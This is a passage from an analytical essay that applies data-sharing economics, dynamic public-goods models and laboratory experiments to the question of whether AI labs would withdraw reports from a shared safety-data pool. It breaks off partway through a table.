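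Several groups have modeled data sharing between competing firms. They mostly study data that improves a product, and ask whether firms will share it rather than whether firms will later withdraw it. Their results are still relevant to withdrawal, because a firm that shares data only while sharing is profitable will want to stop when it no longer is.

*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) models firms whose production costs fall as they get more data, with diminishing returns. In the model, two firms with the same kind of data share either all of it or none, and they share only if both expect higher profits. If their products don't compete, sharing always raises their profits. If their products do compete, a firm gains only when its rival contributes a large enough fraction of the combined data. The required fraction is higher when the products are more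 alike, and also when the learning task is easy enough that extra data adds little.

Their formula gives a threshold of one third if the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the similarity of their products is 0.5 (where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), and doubling the data halves the part of the cost that data can reduce. A firm with 60 records would then share with a rival that has 40, but not with one that has 25. If the firms compete on price and their products are almost identical, the threshold approaches one half, and two firms of clearly different sizes will never agree to share.

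Tsoy and Konstantinov also let the two firms bargain over sharing part of their data. The smaller firm then shares everything, while the larger one shares less the greater its lead in data. With ten times as much data as its rival, and the same values as before, it would share only about 0.2 percent. In simulations with three or four firms, the groups that agreed to share were smaller when products were more alike and the task was easier. By this logic, labs that sell similar chatbots would have little reason to share, but the difficulty of learning from rare failures would give them more. A lab that joined a pool when all members had similar amounts of data might also want to leave once it had more than the others.

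*Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2024) studies two firms that sell their models' predictions to customers who differ in how much they value quality. The table applies the paper's formulas to invented quality levels.

| | Weaker firm's quality | Stronger firm's quality | Weaker firm's revenue | Stronger firm's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
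| Neither shares | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.105 |
| Only the weaker firm shares | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.019 | 0.135 |
| Both share everything | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

When both firms share everything, their models become equally good, and each undercuts the other until the price reaches zero. When only the weaker firm shares, both earn more because the quality gap widens and they compete less for the same customers.

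Werner and colleagues then design a scheme in which both firms share, but the stronger firm helps the weaker one only as much as it can without losing revenue. Neither firm has a reason to leave at any step. The scheme depends on the firms exchanging information honestly. It also deals only with exit. A firm that leaves cannot take back the help it has given, and both firms keep the quality they have reached.

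Sharing among rivals looks more promising in a newer model. In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) assume that a firm with a better model attracts more customers and sells to more of those it attracts. They prove that some sharing arrangement always leaves every firm better off, and they construct one that raises all profits by the same percentage. Suppose two firms have 300 and 100 records, and a firm with n records sells to a fraction n/(n + 100) of the customers it attracts. Under that arrangement, the larger firm would receive all 100 of the smaller firm's records and give about 14 in return. Both firms' profits would rise by 6.7 percent, and they would still divide the market 60 to 40.

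Using data from the hotel-booking site Expedia, Colin-Mourre and colleagues calculated profit gains of 8 to 68 percent. The gains were largest when the prediction task was hard and several firms had similar amounts of data. They also tested whether a firm could profit by hiding some of its data, which resembles a quiet withdrawal. The firm gained at most 0.04 percent if it acted alone and 1.4 percent if a second firm also hid data, because hiding data reduces what a firm gets back from the pool.

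However, these arrangements protect profits and might be a poor way to share safety data. If the smaller firm were a lab that received 14 of its rival's 300 jailbreak reports, its users would still be exposed to most of the flaws the larger lab knew about.

Competition can also reduce contributions after firms have agreed to work together. *Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham, 2026) simulates organizations that train a shared model and decide how much artificial data to generate for it. Stronger competition led them to generate less and lowered their combined payoff. Payments between the organizations offset part of the loss.

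Gal-Or and Ghose reach nearly the opposite conclusion about security information. In their model of two firms, more competition leads to more sharing, and larger firms share more than smaller ones. Their result differs because when one firm reveals its security breaches, customers gain confidence in the other firm's defenses too, so demand rises and the firms have less need to cut prices. The firms' sharing choices are strategic complements, so if one shares less, the other does too. The result holds only if a rival's spending on security doesn't draw away too many customers. If a firm's disclosures reduced demand for its rival, neither would share anything.

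AI safety data probably includes both kinds of information. A report on a jailbreak that works on every model resembles a security warning, since an attack on one lab can damage trust in all of them. An evaluation result that reveals how a lab improved its model is more like the product data in the other studies, and a lab has more reason to keep it from rivals.

Sharing on a large enough scale could weaken the rivalry between labs. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for commercial leadership but share the risk of a catastrophe. In an illustrative calculation, three racing labs get through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months. Under a common rule on research, it would take them 69 months. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to that same pace without the rule, because none could get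 ahead. A lab free to stop publishing could presumably restart the race, though deleting its old findings would matter much less.

### Fewer labs to hide among

If six labs pool their reports with the names removed, an outsider with no other information has a one in six chance of guessing which lab wrote a given report. A member lab can rule itself out, so its chance is one in five. If four labs leave and withdraw their reports, each of the two remaining labs knows who wrote every remaining report.

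Like the clean-up cost, this loss of anonymity rises when other members withdraw, grows with the number of records a member still has in the pool, and disappears if the member removes them all. It therefore gives members a reason to withdraw when others do.

Suppose a lab would lose 0.6 per record if identified. Its expected loss per record is 0.6 divided by the number of labs, or 0.10 with six labs, 0.12 with five, 0.15 with four, 0.20 with three and 0.30 with two. Each departure raises the expected loss by more than the one before, whereas in the clean-up formula identical members each add the same amount.

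Now suppose the six labs would tolerate costs of up to 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 per record. At 0.10, they all stay. If the most tolerant lab withdraws because of a lawsuit, the cost rises to 0.12 and the least tolerant lab leaves. That raises the cost to 0.15 and the next lab leaves, and so on until the pool is empty.

Some labs would be exposed sooner than these averages suggest. In *Beyond Right to be Forgotten*, a withdrawal does the most harm to users whose data resembles the data withdrawn, and the same would be true here. If only two labs offer an agent that fills in web forms and one of them leaves, any remaining report about such an agent would identify the other lab.

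A lab weakens the pool's anonymity less by leaving than by deleting its old reports. If those reports stay, the lab could still have written any of the old reports in the pool, so only new reports become easier to trace. Admitting more labs, as the Frontier Model Forum hopes to do, could also restore some anonymity.

Gal-Or and Ghose include a similar effect in their model, but it works through customers. They assume that a firm loses less from a leak about its own breaches if its rival has also shared, because customers have less reason to switch to a rival whose breaches may come out too. In one of their formulas, with numbers chosen for illustration, a firm that shares everything has a leakage cost of 1 if its rival also shares everything and 3 if its rival shares nothing. A rival's withdrawal would then triple the leakage cost for a firm that stayed, even if everyone already knew who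 had written each report.

### Who grants the right

A person's right to take data back comes from data protection law. The best-known example is the right to erasure in Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and Han and colleagues point to similar laws in California and China. Because these laws protect people, a lab could not use them to reclaim a report about its own model. But an engineer named in the report or a user whose conversation it quotes might be able to, so a safety pool would need a way to remove personal details without discarding the whole report.

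A lab's right to withdraw would have to come from a contract or a new statute. This gives the members of a pool more freedom to set the terms than a company that holds personal data. People generally cannot sign away their right to erasure, but labs could agree in advance to leave certain records in the pool permanently. They could also give themselves a very generous right to withdraw, since they would draft the agreement themselves.

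A contract binds only those who sign it. If a member passed a lab's report to a government agency that had not signed, the lab could not use the contract to make the agency delete its copy. A statute could bind the agency, and could also grant or deny a right to withdraw to labs that had never joined the pool.

### How often individuals withdraw

Health research offers some evidence of how people use a right to withdraw. UK Biobank holds health data and samples from about half a million volunteers. Those who withdraw can ask it to stop contacting them, to stop collecting new information about them as well, or to do both and destroy what it already has. It describes the number who have withdrawn as "very small".

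*How can I leave the programme?* describes two ways to leave Our Future Health, another British health study. What it calls partial withdrawal ends contact and the collection of new records but leaves existing data in use, so it is a form of exit rather than withdrawal. Under full withdrawal, the study destroys the person's data, except for some it must keep for purposes such as auditing, but it cannot remove the data from research already done.

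In April 2026, UK Biobank discovered that people with access to its data through Chinese research institutions had offered some of it for sale online. The data did not include names or addresses. UK Biobank wrote to every participant so that they could decide whether to stay. In June, its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) described the number of withdrawal requests as still low, though only a few weeks had passed and the summary gave no figure.

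Patients of England's National Health Service (NHS) seem to have responded more visibly to a different worry, mistrust of Palantir, an American company that supplies the NHS with data software. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, reports that the number who refuse to let the service share their data rose by about 60,000 in four months, an increase equal to about 0.1 percent of England's population. The health minister, James Frith, blamed the rise on that mistrust.

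These low rates would do little to protect a pool of six labs. If 1 percent of UK Biobank's volunteers, about 5,000 people, withdrew each year, researchers would hardly notice. If each of six labs had a 1 percent chance of withdrawing in any year, the chance of at least one withdrawal within ten years would be about 45 percent. That withdrawal would remove a sixth of the data if the labs had contributed equally. The calculation assumes that the labs decide independently, but a single court ruling on incident reports could give all six a reason to withdraw at once.

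Labs would probably withdraw data more often than volunteers do. A volunteer has to hear about a problem, then find and submit a withdrawal form, often for little personal benefit. A lab employs lawyers whose job is to notice when an old report has become a legal risk.

The table compares an individual user with a lab and gives the likely effect of each difference on a lab's withdrawals.

| | Individual user | Lab | Likely effect on a lab's withdrawals |
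|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the pool | Up to billions of members | About six members | Fewer if the lab depends on the combined data; more threats to withdraw if it doesn't |
| Value of withdrawn data | Lost to the shared model | The lab keeps its copy and the lesson | More |
| Clean-up after its own withdrawal | Too small to notice | Large enough to matter | Fewer partial withdrawals |
| Cost of leaving data in | Mostly privacy, fairly steady | Liability and reputation, with sudden jumps | More, in bursts |
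| Rivalry | None | Other members may be competitors | More exit if reports help rivals win customers; less if they build trust in the whole industry |
| Anonymity | Hardly affected by one departure | Weaker with each departure | More, as labs follow one another out |
| Legal basis | Data protection law | Contract or a new statute | Fewer if labs agree to limits; more if they write themselves a broad right |
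| Attention to old data | Usually little | Regular review by lawyers | More |

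## Contributions that can be taken back over time

In Ding and colleagues' game, members decide only once how much data to leave in the pool. But a pool of incident reports grows over years, and a lab that adds a report today has to consider what the others will do with theirs next year. In *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* (2014), Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey analyze how a public good builds up when members can add to it in every period. They simplify the model in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (2016). Their examples are roads, art collections and open land, so applying the model to safety data is an inference.

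In each period, every member receives the same amount of resources and divides it between its own use and the pool. Each unit a member keeps is worth 1 to that member. Everything in the pool, called the stock, carries over to the next period and gives every member a benefit of α√stock per period, where α measures how useful the good is. If α is 4, a stock of 100 gives each member 40 per period, and a stock of 400 gives 80.

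The discount factor, δ, is the present value of a payoff of 1 that arrives one period later. A benefit of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, which is 4 if δ is 0.75 and 10 if δ is 0.9.

Members can withdraw reversible contributions from the pool without penalty, but irreversible contributions stay there forever. Each unit withdrawn is worth 1 to the member that takes it, and no member may remove more than an equal share of the stock in one period.

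### Three long-run levels

Battaglini and colleagues first look for a Markov equilibrium, in which members respond only to the current size of the pool and not to who did what before. With n members, the stock eventually settles at one of these levels:

- reversible contributions: *(αn / (2(n − δ)))²*
- irreversible contributions: *(α / (2(1 − δ)))²*
- joint optimum, the best level for all members together: *(αn / (2(1 − δ)))²*

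The table gives the results for α = 4. The first column uses values from the laboratory experiment in the 2016 paper, and the second is for a group with as many members as the Frontier Model Forum.

| Long-run stock | Three members, δ = 0.75 | Six members, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible contributions | 7.11 | 5.5 |
| Irreversible contributions | 64 | 400 |
| Joint optimum | 576 | 14,400 |

The gaps in benefits are smaller than the gaps in stock, because each further unit adds less than the one before. With six members, each gets about 9 per period from the reversible pool, 80 from the irreversible one and 480 at the optimum. Making contributions permanent is a large improvement, but it leaves the pool far too small. The pool grows only to the size one member would build alone, because each member ignores how its contributions benefit the others.

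### Why the reversible pool stays small

Suppose three members have a reversible pool of 7.11 units and one of them considers adding another unit. The addition would bring that member a benefit of 0.75 in the current period. In the next period, the pool would be one unit too large, so each member would take out a third of a unit, which is worth 0.25 after discounting. The member that added the unit would give up 1 and get back 1 in total, so it has no reason to add anything.

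If contributions are permanent, the unit brings its contributor about 0.75 in every period, which is worth 3 today, and it costs only 1. Members therefore keep adding units until a permanent unit is worth exactly 1 to the member that adds it. The pool then holds 64 units, and each brings its contributor 0.25 per period.

In this reversible equilibrium, nobody withdraws anything. The pool rises from zero to 7.11 and stays there because members expect that any further contribution would prompt withdrawals. The right to withdraw might therefore keep a safety pool smaller even if no withdrawals are recorded.

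A lab can delete its own reports but not a rival's, so no lab needs to worry that others will take away what it has shared. But if one lab adds ten reports, the others could respond by deleting ten of their own. In the model, this has the same effect as removing the new reports, because only the total number of reports matters.

Members who can't withdraw their contributions can still add less later. When the permanent pool holds 36 units, an extra unit raises the next period's stock by only 0.83, because the members together add 0.17 less than they otherwise would. The pool therefore grows slowly. Three members with a combined 60 units per period could reach the optimum of 576 in ten periods if they contributed everything. In the irreversible equilibrium, they have about 21 units after one period and 44 after ten, and the total approaches 64 but never reaches it.

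The comparison also depends on which reversible equilibrium the members reach. In the three-member example, any level from 7.11 to 64 can be the long-run result of some Markov equilibrium. Battaglini and colleagues single out 7.11 because it belongs to the only equilibrium that is "strictly concave", which means a member always has a single best choice. In the equilibria with larger pools, members are indifferent over a range of contributions, and each expects the others to leave part of any extra unit in place. This reason for choosing the lowest level is mathematical, and labs might well settle on a higher one.

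*The Free Rider Problem* (2012), an earlier working paper by Battaglini and colleagues, shows that a reversible pool can also overshoot and undershoot its long-run level, or under some conditions cycle forever. A permanent pool whose contents never lose value has only one long-run level, which is the highest one possible for a reversible pool. A right to withdraw therefore makes a small pool possible without ruling out larger ones.

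These results require members to react to one another. *Continuous-Time Public Good Contribution under Uncertainty* (Ferrari, Riedel and Steg, 2018) studies permanent contributions by members that plan ahead, take the others' plans as given, and do not react when somebody departs from them. In a case that the paper solves in full, neither irreversibility nor uncertainty changes the degree of free riding. Labs would have more to fear from one another's responses if they reviewed their reports every few months than if they fixed their contributions years in advance.

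### When safety data ages

Safety data loses value as labs retire models and fix flaws. The full model represents this loss as depreciation, a fixed fraction of the stock that disappears each period. The next table shows the results of the model's formulas for the six-member example, assuming the members have enough resources to maintain the optimum.

| Value lost per period | Reversible | Irreversible | Joint optimum |
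|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 400 | 14,400 |
| 5 percent | 5.4 | 84 | 6,849 |
| 20 percent | 5.2 | 17 | 1,837 |

When data ages, the lowest level hardly changes if members can withdraw their contributions, but it falls sharply if they cannot. Members who cannot withdraw old data can still let the pool shrink by not replacing it, so they no longer expect a contribution to last. If all data became useless after one period, the two regimes would be identical because there would be nothing left to withdraw.

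The figures for irreversible contributions apply to the equilibrium that Battaglini and colleagues construct. When data ages, a permanent pool may have other equilibria, some with more data. As members become more patient, the highest long-run level of data approaches the optimum, whether or not contributions can be withdrawn.

A ban on withdrawal would therefore achieve little for a collection of jailbreaks that lose most of their value within months, but it could matter much more for near-miss reports. The difference is probably larger than in the model, where every unit loses value at the same rate, because an old near-miss report can gain value as similar ones arrive.

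### Withdrawal as a punishment

The analysis so far assumes that members ignore one another's past conduct. They could instead agree to build the pool up to the joint optimum and, if the total ever falls short of the plan, to all withdraw data until the pool is back at the low reversible level. The right to withdraw would then let members punish free riders.

Take six members with a pool of 14,400 units and a discount factor of 0.9. A member that leaves its data in place gets 480 in every period, which is worth 4,800 today. If it withdraws its full share instead, it gets:

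- 2,400 units immediately
- a benefit of 438 in that period from the 12,000 units that remain
- about 2,000 units in the next period, when everyone empties the pool, worth 1,799 today
- about 9 per period from then on, worth 85 today

This adds up to 4,722, less than 4,800, so the member leaves its data in. In their 2016 paper, Battaglini and colleagues prove that such a threat can support the optimum if members are patient enough. With this benefit formula, the discount factor must be at least about 0.80 for three members, 0.86 for five and 0.875 for six. At 0.75, three members cannot sustain the full 576 units with this threat, but they can sustain 520. A better-designed punishment might work with less patient members.

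If contributions are permanent, no threat can get members to contribute the optimal amount. Suppose the same six members have built up 13,800 units and each has agreed to add another 100 to reach 14,400. If all six do so, each gains slightly, receiving benefits worth about 101 for the 100 it contributes. But if one member keeps its 100 units while the others add theirs, it loses benefits worth only about 17. The others can't take back what they have contributed. They can only refuse to add more, which does the member little harm because the pool is almost complete.

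Breaking the final 600 units into smaller instalments doesn't solve the problem, because close to the optimum the members' joint gain from finishing shrinks faster than the amount each can save by stopping. In *Achievable Outcomes of Dynamic Contribution Games*, Matthews (2011; journal version 2013) proves that permanent contributions always fall short of the optimum if members discount the future, benefits change smoothly with contributions, and each contribution helps everyone else.

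Whether a right to withdraw harms the pool depends on the kind of equilibrium. In the Markov equilibria that Battaglini and colleagues compare, the right makes the pool smaller. If members are patient enough, respond to past conduct and reach the best equilibrium open to them, a pool with the right is at least as large as one without it, and it can reach an optimum that a pool of permanent contributions cannot.

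### Giving a little at a time

Members who cannot take contributions back can protect themselves by contributing a little at a time. In the jailbreak example from the beginning, sharing a report lowered the sharing lab's payoff by 3 and raised the payoff of each of the other two labs by 2. Suppose each of the three labs has 100 such reports. If they agreed to share them all at once, each lab would do best to withhold its own, and the others could not retaliate afterwards.

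They could instead share in instalments and stop for good if anyone missed one. With a discount factor of 0.9, this works if each lab first shares about 17 reports and makes every later instalment five sixths the size of the one before. A lab that skipped the first instalment would save 50 but lose future gains also worth 50. Each lab would have shared about 60 reports after five periods and 84 after ten. This protection delays sharing, and in the meantime attackers could still use the jailbreaks the labs have not yet shared.

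Matthews recounts that Marx and Matthews (2000) and Lockwood and Thomas (2002) worked out equilibria of this kind. Lockwood and Thomas studied two members with identical payoffs and found that, when benefits change smoothly, even the best equilibrium that treats both alike leaves contributions too low. The shortfall disappears as the discount factor approaches 1. Matthews extends this to larger groups whose members always do best in the short run by adding nothing more, like the labs in the jailbreak example.

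A higher discount factor can mean that members care more about the future, but Matthews stresses the interpretation that periods are shorter. Labs that exchanged reports monthly could respond to a missed instalment sooner than labs that exchanged them yearly. The monthly group could then complete most of the sharing quickly, even if it still needed many small steps.

A pool can also avoid the problem of the last instalment if finishing it brings a large benefit. Suppose a test set is useless until it contains 100 jailbreaks, and two labs value the complete set at 60 and 80 jailbreaks' worth of effort. If the labs take turns and are patient enough, a result by Compte and Jehiel (2003), cited by Matthews, implies that the only equilibrium is for the first lab to supply 20 and the second to supply the remaining 80. Neither has to threaten the other, because the first lab knows that the second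 will finish the set, and the second gains nothing by waiting.

Gradual giving works only for some divisions of the work. In one of Matthews's examples, the joint optimum for three members is 9 units, and they can approach it only if each contributes between 1 and 5. Two members alone would stop at 4 units, the best total for the two of them. If the third contributed nothing, one of the other two would do better to stop at some point before the total reached 9. So a permanent pool of three such labs could not come close to its optimum while one of them contributed nothing.

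### Which answer fits labs

Battaglini and colleagues defend the Markov approach as natural for large groups of anonymous members, where nobody tracks what a particular member did. This description fits a keyboard's users better than it fits the Frontier Model Forum, whose six member firms deal with one another year after year and can more easily reward and punish past conduct.

But the threat of mass withdrawal would be hard to carry out. Suppose one of the six members has taken out its 2,400 units, leaving 12,000 in the pool. If the other five leave their data in, each can expect benefits worth about 4,382. If they respond by emptying the pool, each gets only about 2,100, including the units it takes out. They have a strong reason to forgive, and a member that expected forgiveness would withdraw in the first place.

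Retaliation by deleting data would also be less effective than taking back the goods in the model, because other labs would keep what they had learned from a deleted report, and its author could not recover the staff time spent writing it. Sharing in instalments seems a better defense for warnings that labs use within weeks. The threat of deletion would be most effective when the pool's value came from a shared test set or database that members could not copy.

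Members also have to know when somebody has broken the agreement. In the model, everyone sees the size of the pool and knows what it should be, so they would notice even a secret withdrawal, though they might not know who made it. But nobody knows how many near misses a real lab should have reported. If a lab contributes ten reports one year and four the next, it may be hiding six or it may have become safer. Wrongly punishing such a lab would destroy a pool in which everyone had behaved well.

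Changes of leadership also affect the calculation. If there were a 5 percent chance in each period that new executives would end the arrangement, a discount factor of 0.9 would effectively fall to 0.855, below the 0.875 that six members need. Admitting more labs would raise the required discount factor, to about 0.92 for ten members, because each lab would receive a smaller share of the benefit that its own restraint preserves.

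The Forum could presumably expel a firm that only takes, which would end that firm's access to new reports but not the other members' access. This is a more precise punishment than withdrawing contributions, but the model leaves it out because it treats the stock as available to all members whatever they have done. Expulsion also works when contributions are permanent, so a pool that can exclude free riders may be able to discipline them without a right to withdraw.

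## Experiments on revocable contributions

In theory, a right to withdraw can either shrink a pool or help its members discipline free riders. Experiments can show which better matches how people behave, although nobody appears to have run one with companies or safety data. The participants in existing experiments were mostly students, who divided small sums between themselves and a common fund.

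### A fund that carries over

Battaglini and colleagues tested their own model on 129 students at the California Institute of Technology and Columbia University. In every period, each student received 20 units in a group of three, or 16 in a group of five, and chose how many to put into a fund that carried over to the next period. After each period, there was a 25 percent chance that a die roll would end the game, which gives the same incentives as a discount factor of 0.75. Each student played ten games, with new groups for each. In half of the sessions, students could take units out of the fund, and in the other half, contributions were permanent.

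The table shows the size of the fund after about ten periods.

| | Markov prediction | Observed median | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, three members | 7 | 16 | 576 |
| Reversible, five members | 6 | 26 | 800 |
| Permanent, three members | 44 | 306 | 576 |
| Permanent, five members | 42 | 350 | 800 |

The permanent funds were 19 times as large as the reversible ones in groups of three and 13 times as large in groups of five. Battaglini and colleagues also scored each fund on a scale from 0 (the Markov prediction) to 1 (the optimum). Reversible funds scored between 0.02 and 0.04, and permanent funds between 0.39 and 0.53.

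The reversible funds fell even further short of the optimum than funds in ordinary public-good experiments, which start from zero every round. Contributions in the ordinary experiments typically fall to between 10 and 20 percent of the optimum after ten rounds, while the reversible funds settled at about 2 percent of their long-run optimum.

In both kinds of session, the median student gave between 10 and 15 units in the first period, while the theory predicts less than 4. When contributions were reversible, students then took much of this back. Withdrawals made up 28 percent of all decisions in groups of three and 36 percent in groups of five, and they became more common as a game went on. When contributions were permanent, students gave less each period but rarely stopped, and their early contributions stayed in the fund.

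The right to withdraw did not work as a deterrent. The students fell far short of the 520 units that a threat to empty the fund could have sustained in groups of three, and of the 1,404 in groups of five. Practice didn't help either, since reversible funds were no larger in the last five games than in the first five, while permanent funds grew.

In the permanent sessions, 79 percent of students gave more after the others had given more, compared with 27 percent in the reversible sessions. Battaglini and colleagues have no good explanation for the difference. They also had 54 students play single-period games whose payoffs included the theoretical value of continuing. When a group of three started with 35 units in the fund, students in these games took out 7.5 units each on average, while those in the multi-period reversible game added 4.2. The prospect of future periods therefore encouraged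 some cooperation, but few groups reached a fund that large, and the two games gave similar results for most smaller funds.

The medians for reversible funds come from only 17 observations in groups of three and 15 in groups of five, because few of those games lasted ten periods, but the gap is so large that the small samples hardly matter. The students' incentives are a bigger problem for applying the result to AI labs. A student who withdrew a unit got its full value back, and could even withdraw units that others had contributed. A lab that deletes a report can do neither, so in ordinary times labs would have less to gain from withdrawal than these students did.

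### Revising a contribution while others watch

Other experimenters have studied much shorter games, in which people revise their contributions within a round while watching what others do. *The Voluntary Contributions Mechanism with Real Time Revisions* (Dorsey, 1992) compared four ways of turning contributions into payoffs. Letting people only increase their contributions led to more of the public good when there was a provision point, a minimum total that the group had to reach. A shared test set that is useless until it contains enough jailbreaks has a provision point, unlike a collection of near-miss reports that improves a little with each new entry.

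In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (2001), Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues gave 50 students at the University of Arizona 50 tokens each in every round. Each token put in the group account paid a third of a token to each of the group's five members, so the group received 1.67 tokens but the contributor only 0.33. Students had 90 seconds to adjust their contributions and could see everyone's current contribution on the screen. Only the amounts in place when time ran out counted. In five groups, students could only increase their contributions, while in the other five they could also decrease them.

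Average contributions over the ten rounds did not differ significantly between the two rules, but with only five groups under each rule, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Contributions declined from round to round in the groups that could take tokens back and held relatively steady in the groups that could not.

Some of the students who could decrease their contributions put in large amounts, left them there until the last few seconds, and then took them out. Kurzban and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to induce others to give. The others lost heavily because tokens withdrawn before the deadline had benefited nobody. A lab could do the same with entries for a test set that the members had not yet started to use, but not quite with a jailbreak report, since the other labs would already have read it.

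A second experiment involved 100 other students in 20 groups. Half the groups saw only the highest current contribution, and half saw only the lowest. Within each half, some groups could only increase their contributions, while others could also decrease them. Contributions rose over the ten rounds only in the groups that saw the lowest contribution and could not decrease their own. They fell in the other three combinations.

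Seeing only the lowest contribution assured students that everyone had committed at least that much, without revealing any generous member they might have exploited. Three of the five groups reached 60 to 100 percent of the maximum in the later rounds, while the other two fell below 10 percent. In the successful groups, students kept their own contributions about one token above the lowest, so the lowest figure climbed steadily. A single member who gives nothing keeps that figure at zero. A student in one of the failed groups did this in seven of the ten rounds and explained afterwards that it was the dominant strategy, meaning the choice that earns the most whatever the others do.

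Making contributions permanent therefore helped only when people also had the right information, and even then one holdout could prevent the benefit. A safety pool could publish the smallest number of reports that any member had contributed, but a lab with few incidents would then look like a free rider.

*Real-time monitoring in a public-goods game* (He and Zhu, 2023) reports an experiment in which a clock raises each player's contribution at regular intervals until the player stops it, and the others can see who has stopped. Players contributed more than in the standard game. When He and Zhu tested the parts of this design separately, announcements alone did not raise contributions, but commitments in small steps and the clock both did.

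### All-or-nothing contributions

Goren, Kurzban and Rapoport (2003) studied irrevocable contributions in *Social loafing vs. social enhancement*. According to McEvoy's *Not It*, their groups had five members with unequal endowments, who lost their contributions if the group didn't reach a fixed threshold.

Goren, Rapoport and Kurzban (2004), in *Revocable commitments to public goods provision under the real-time protocol of play*, then let players withdraw their contributions at any time during the round. Each player could contribute everything or nothing, and they could not communicate. Contributions were considerably higher than when everyone decided simultaneously, and they did not decline as the game was repeated, but they were still significantly lower than in the 2003 experiment.

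This is the most favorable result for revocable contributions, but the right to withdraw may not have caused it. Before deciding, players in the real-time game could also see who had contributed, which players who decide simultaneously cannot do. Comparing the 2003 and 2004 experiments isolates the right to withdraw, and permanent contributions did better in that comparison. These were separate studies, though, so differences between the participants may account for part of the gap.

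### Promises about future contributions

Binding commitments do not always raise contributions. Halloran, Walker and Williams (2006), in *The voluntary provision of a public good with binding multi-round commitments*, gave members of four-person groups the option of binding themselves to a minimum contribution for each of the next five rounds. Average contributions were no higher than without this option, and the results varied more from group to group.

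A rule that forbids members from giving less than in the previous round can backfire. Gallier and Sturm (2021), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, found that people under such a rule gave less at the beginning, because a generous start would have committed them to keep giving generously and exposed them to free riders. Their contributions rose over time, but not enough to make up for the low start.

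In *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) also found lower contributions under the rule, though a minimum contribution that bound the whole group offset the drop. This confirmation is only partly independent, because 57 of the 76 groups in their comparison with and without the rule came from Gallier and Sturm's earlier experiment.

*More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) reports a newer experiment with 368 participants in groups of four. Preventing participants from taking back contributions made no meaningful difference, but letting them contribute in smaller steps did. Each participant received 100 units per round. Those who made one decision per round contributed 31.5 on average, while those who could contribute in up to five instalments, none of which they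 could take back within the round, contributed 59.5. The paper's explanation is that small steps protect contributors from free riders, as in the theory of gradual sharing.

These experiments and those of Battaglini and colleagues tested different rules, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. A student who had put 15 units into a permanent fund could contribute nothing in the next period. Under a rule against giving less, the same student would have had to contribute at least 15 again. For a pool of safety data, a permanent fund is like a ban on deleting old reports, while a rule against giving less is like a ban on leaving the pool or sharing fewer reports than the year before. The experiments give some support to the ban on deletion and suggest that the ban on leaving would make labs cautious from the start.

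### Starting with everything in the fund

Contributors in most of these games start from nothing, but labs that gain a right to withdraw data may already have shared it under a legal duty. *Voluntary Contributions by Consent or Dissent* (Tan, Breitmoser and Bolle, 2010) reports an experiment with this structure. In the dissent game, each of three players starts with a full contribution of 10 euros and can only reduce it. In the consent game, each starts at zero and can only add. Both games end when nobody changes their contribution for a round, and payoffs depend only on the final contributions.

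In theory, a public good with a higher return is more vulnerable to withdrawal. Every euro in the fund pays each player either 0.40 or 0.60 euros. At the lower return, each player receives 12 euros if all three leave their money in. If one withdraws everything, the other two are left with 8 euros each, so they do better to withdraw as well, and everyone ends up with 10. A player who foresees this has no reason to withdraw first. At the higher return, two players who stay after the third has left still get 12 euros each, which is more than the 10 they would get if everyone withdrew. They may well stay, and the third then gets 22 euros instead of the 18 from leaving the money in.

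The experiment had 204 participants in Germany. Of these, 48 played the consent game, 60 played the basic dissent game and the rest played a variant of the dissent game. Everyone played six games at one return and six at the other, in changing groups. The table gives average final contributions out of 10 euros. The later figures come from students who had already played six games at the other return.

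| | Return 0.40, first game | Return 0.40, games 7–12 | Return 0.60, first game | Return 0.60, games 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent (start at 0, only add) | 3.88 | 1.91 | 4.92 | 4.65 |
| Dissent (start at 10, only withdraw) | 0.93 | 6.31 | 3.13 | 6.38 |

Experienced students in the dissent game left more than 60 percent of the money in the fund. At the lower return, this was more than three times what students in the consent game put in. At the higher return, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant in a direct comparison of averages. These experienced students left about the same amount at both returns, contrary to the theory. Tan and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to match what others leave in.

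The first games are probably the better guide to what labs would do, because labs with a new right to withdraw would not get six practice games. At the lower return, inexperienced students withdrew more than 90 percent of the fund, and they took several games to learn that withdrawing would prompt the others to withdraw too. Students who withdrew also gained nothing until the final settlement, after the others had responded, whereas a lab may already have used its rivals' reports by the time it deletes its own.

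A variant of the dissent game suggests that contributions can recover. After a game ended, its three players could vote to restart it for a fee of 1 euro each, provided all of them agreed. Players restarted eight games when they could see one another's votes and none when the votes were secret. In the restarted games, average contributions rose from zero to 60 percent at the lower return and 78 percent at the higher one.

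### Leaving for fear of being left

In *Of the stability of partnerships when individuals have outside options*, Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2015) studied leaving a partnership rather than withdrawing a contribution. They paired 316 participants, almost all students in Jena, and let them choose in each period between a joint project and working alone. Participants then decided how much effort to put in, with more effort raising their chance of success. Partners in a joint project could see whether it succeeded but not how hard the other had worked. Anyone who left could return in the next period.

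The experimenters varied how attractive it was to work alone. In some sessions, participants either could not leave or earned nothing if they left. In others, a person working alone got either no help or a bonus equivalent to 2 or 4 units of a partner's effort.

| Option of working alone | Periods in which both partners took part | Average payoff, joint projects | Average payoff overall |
|---|---|---|---|
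| None | 100% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
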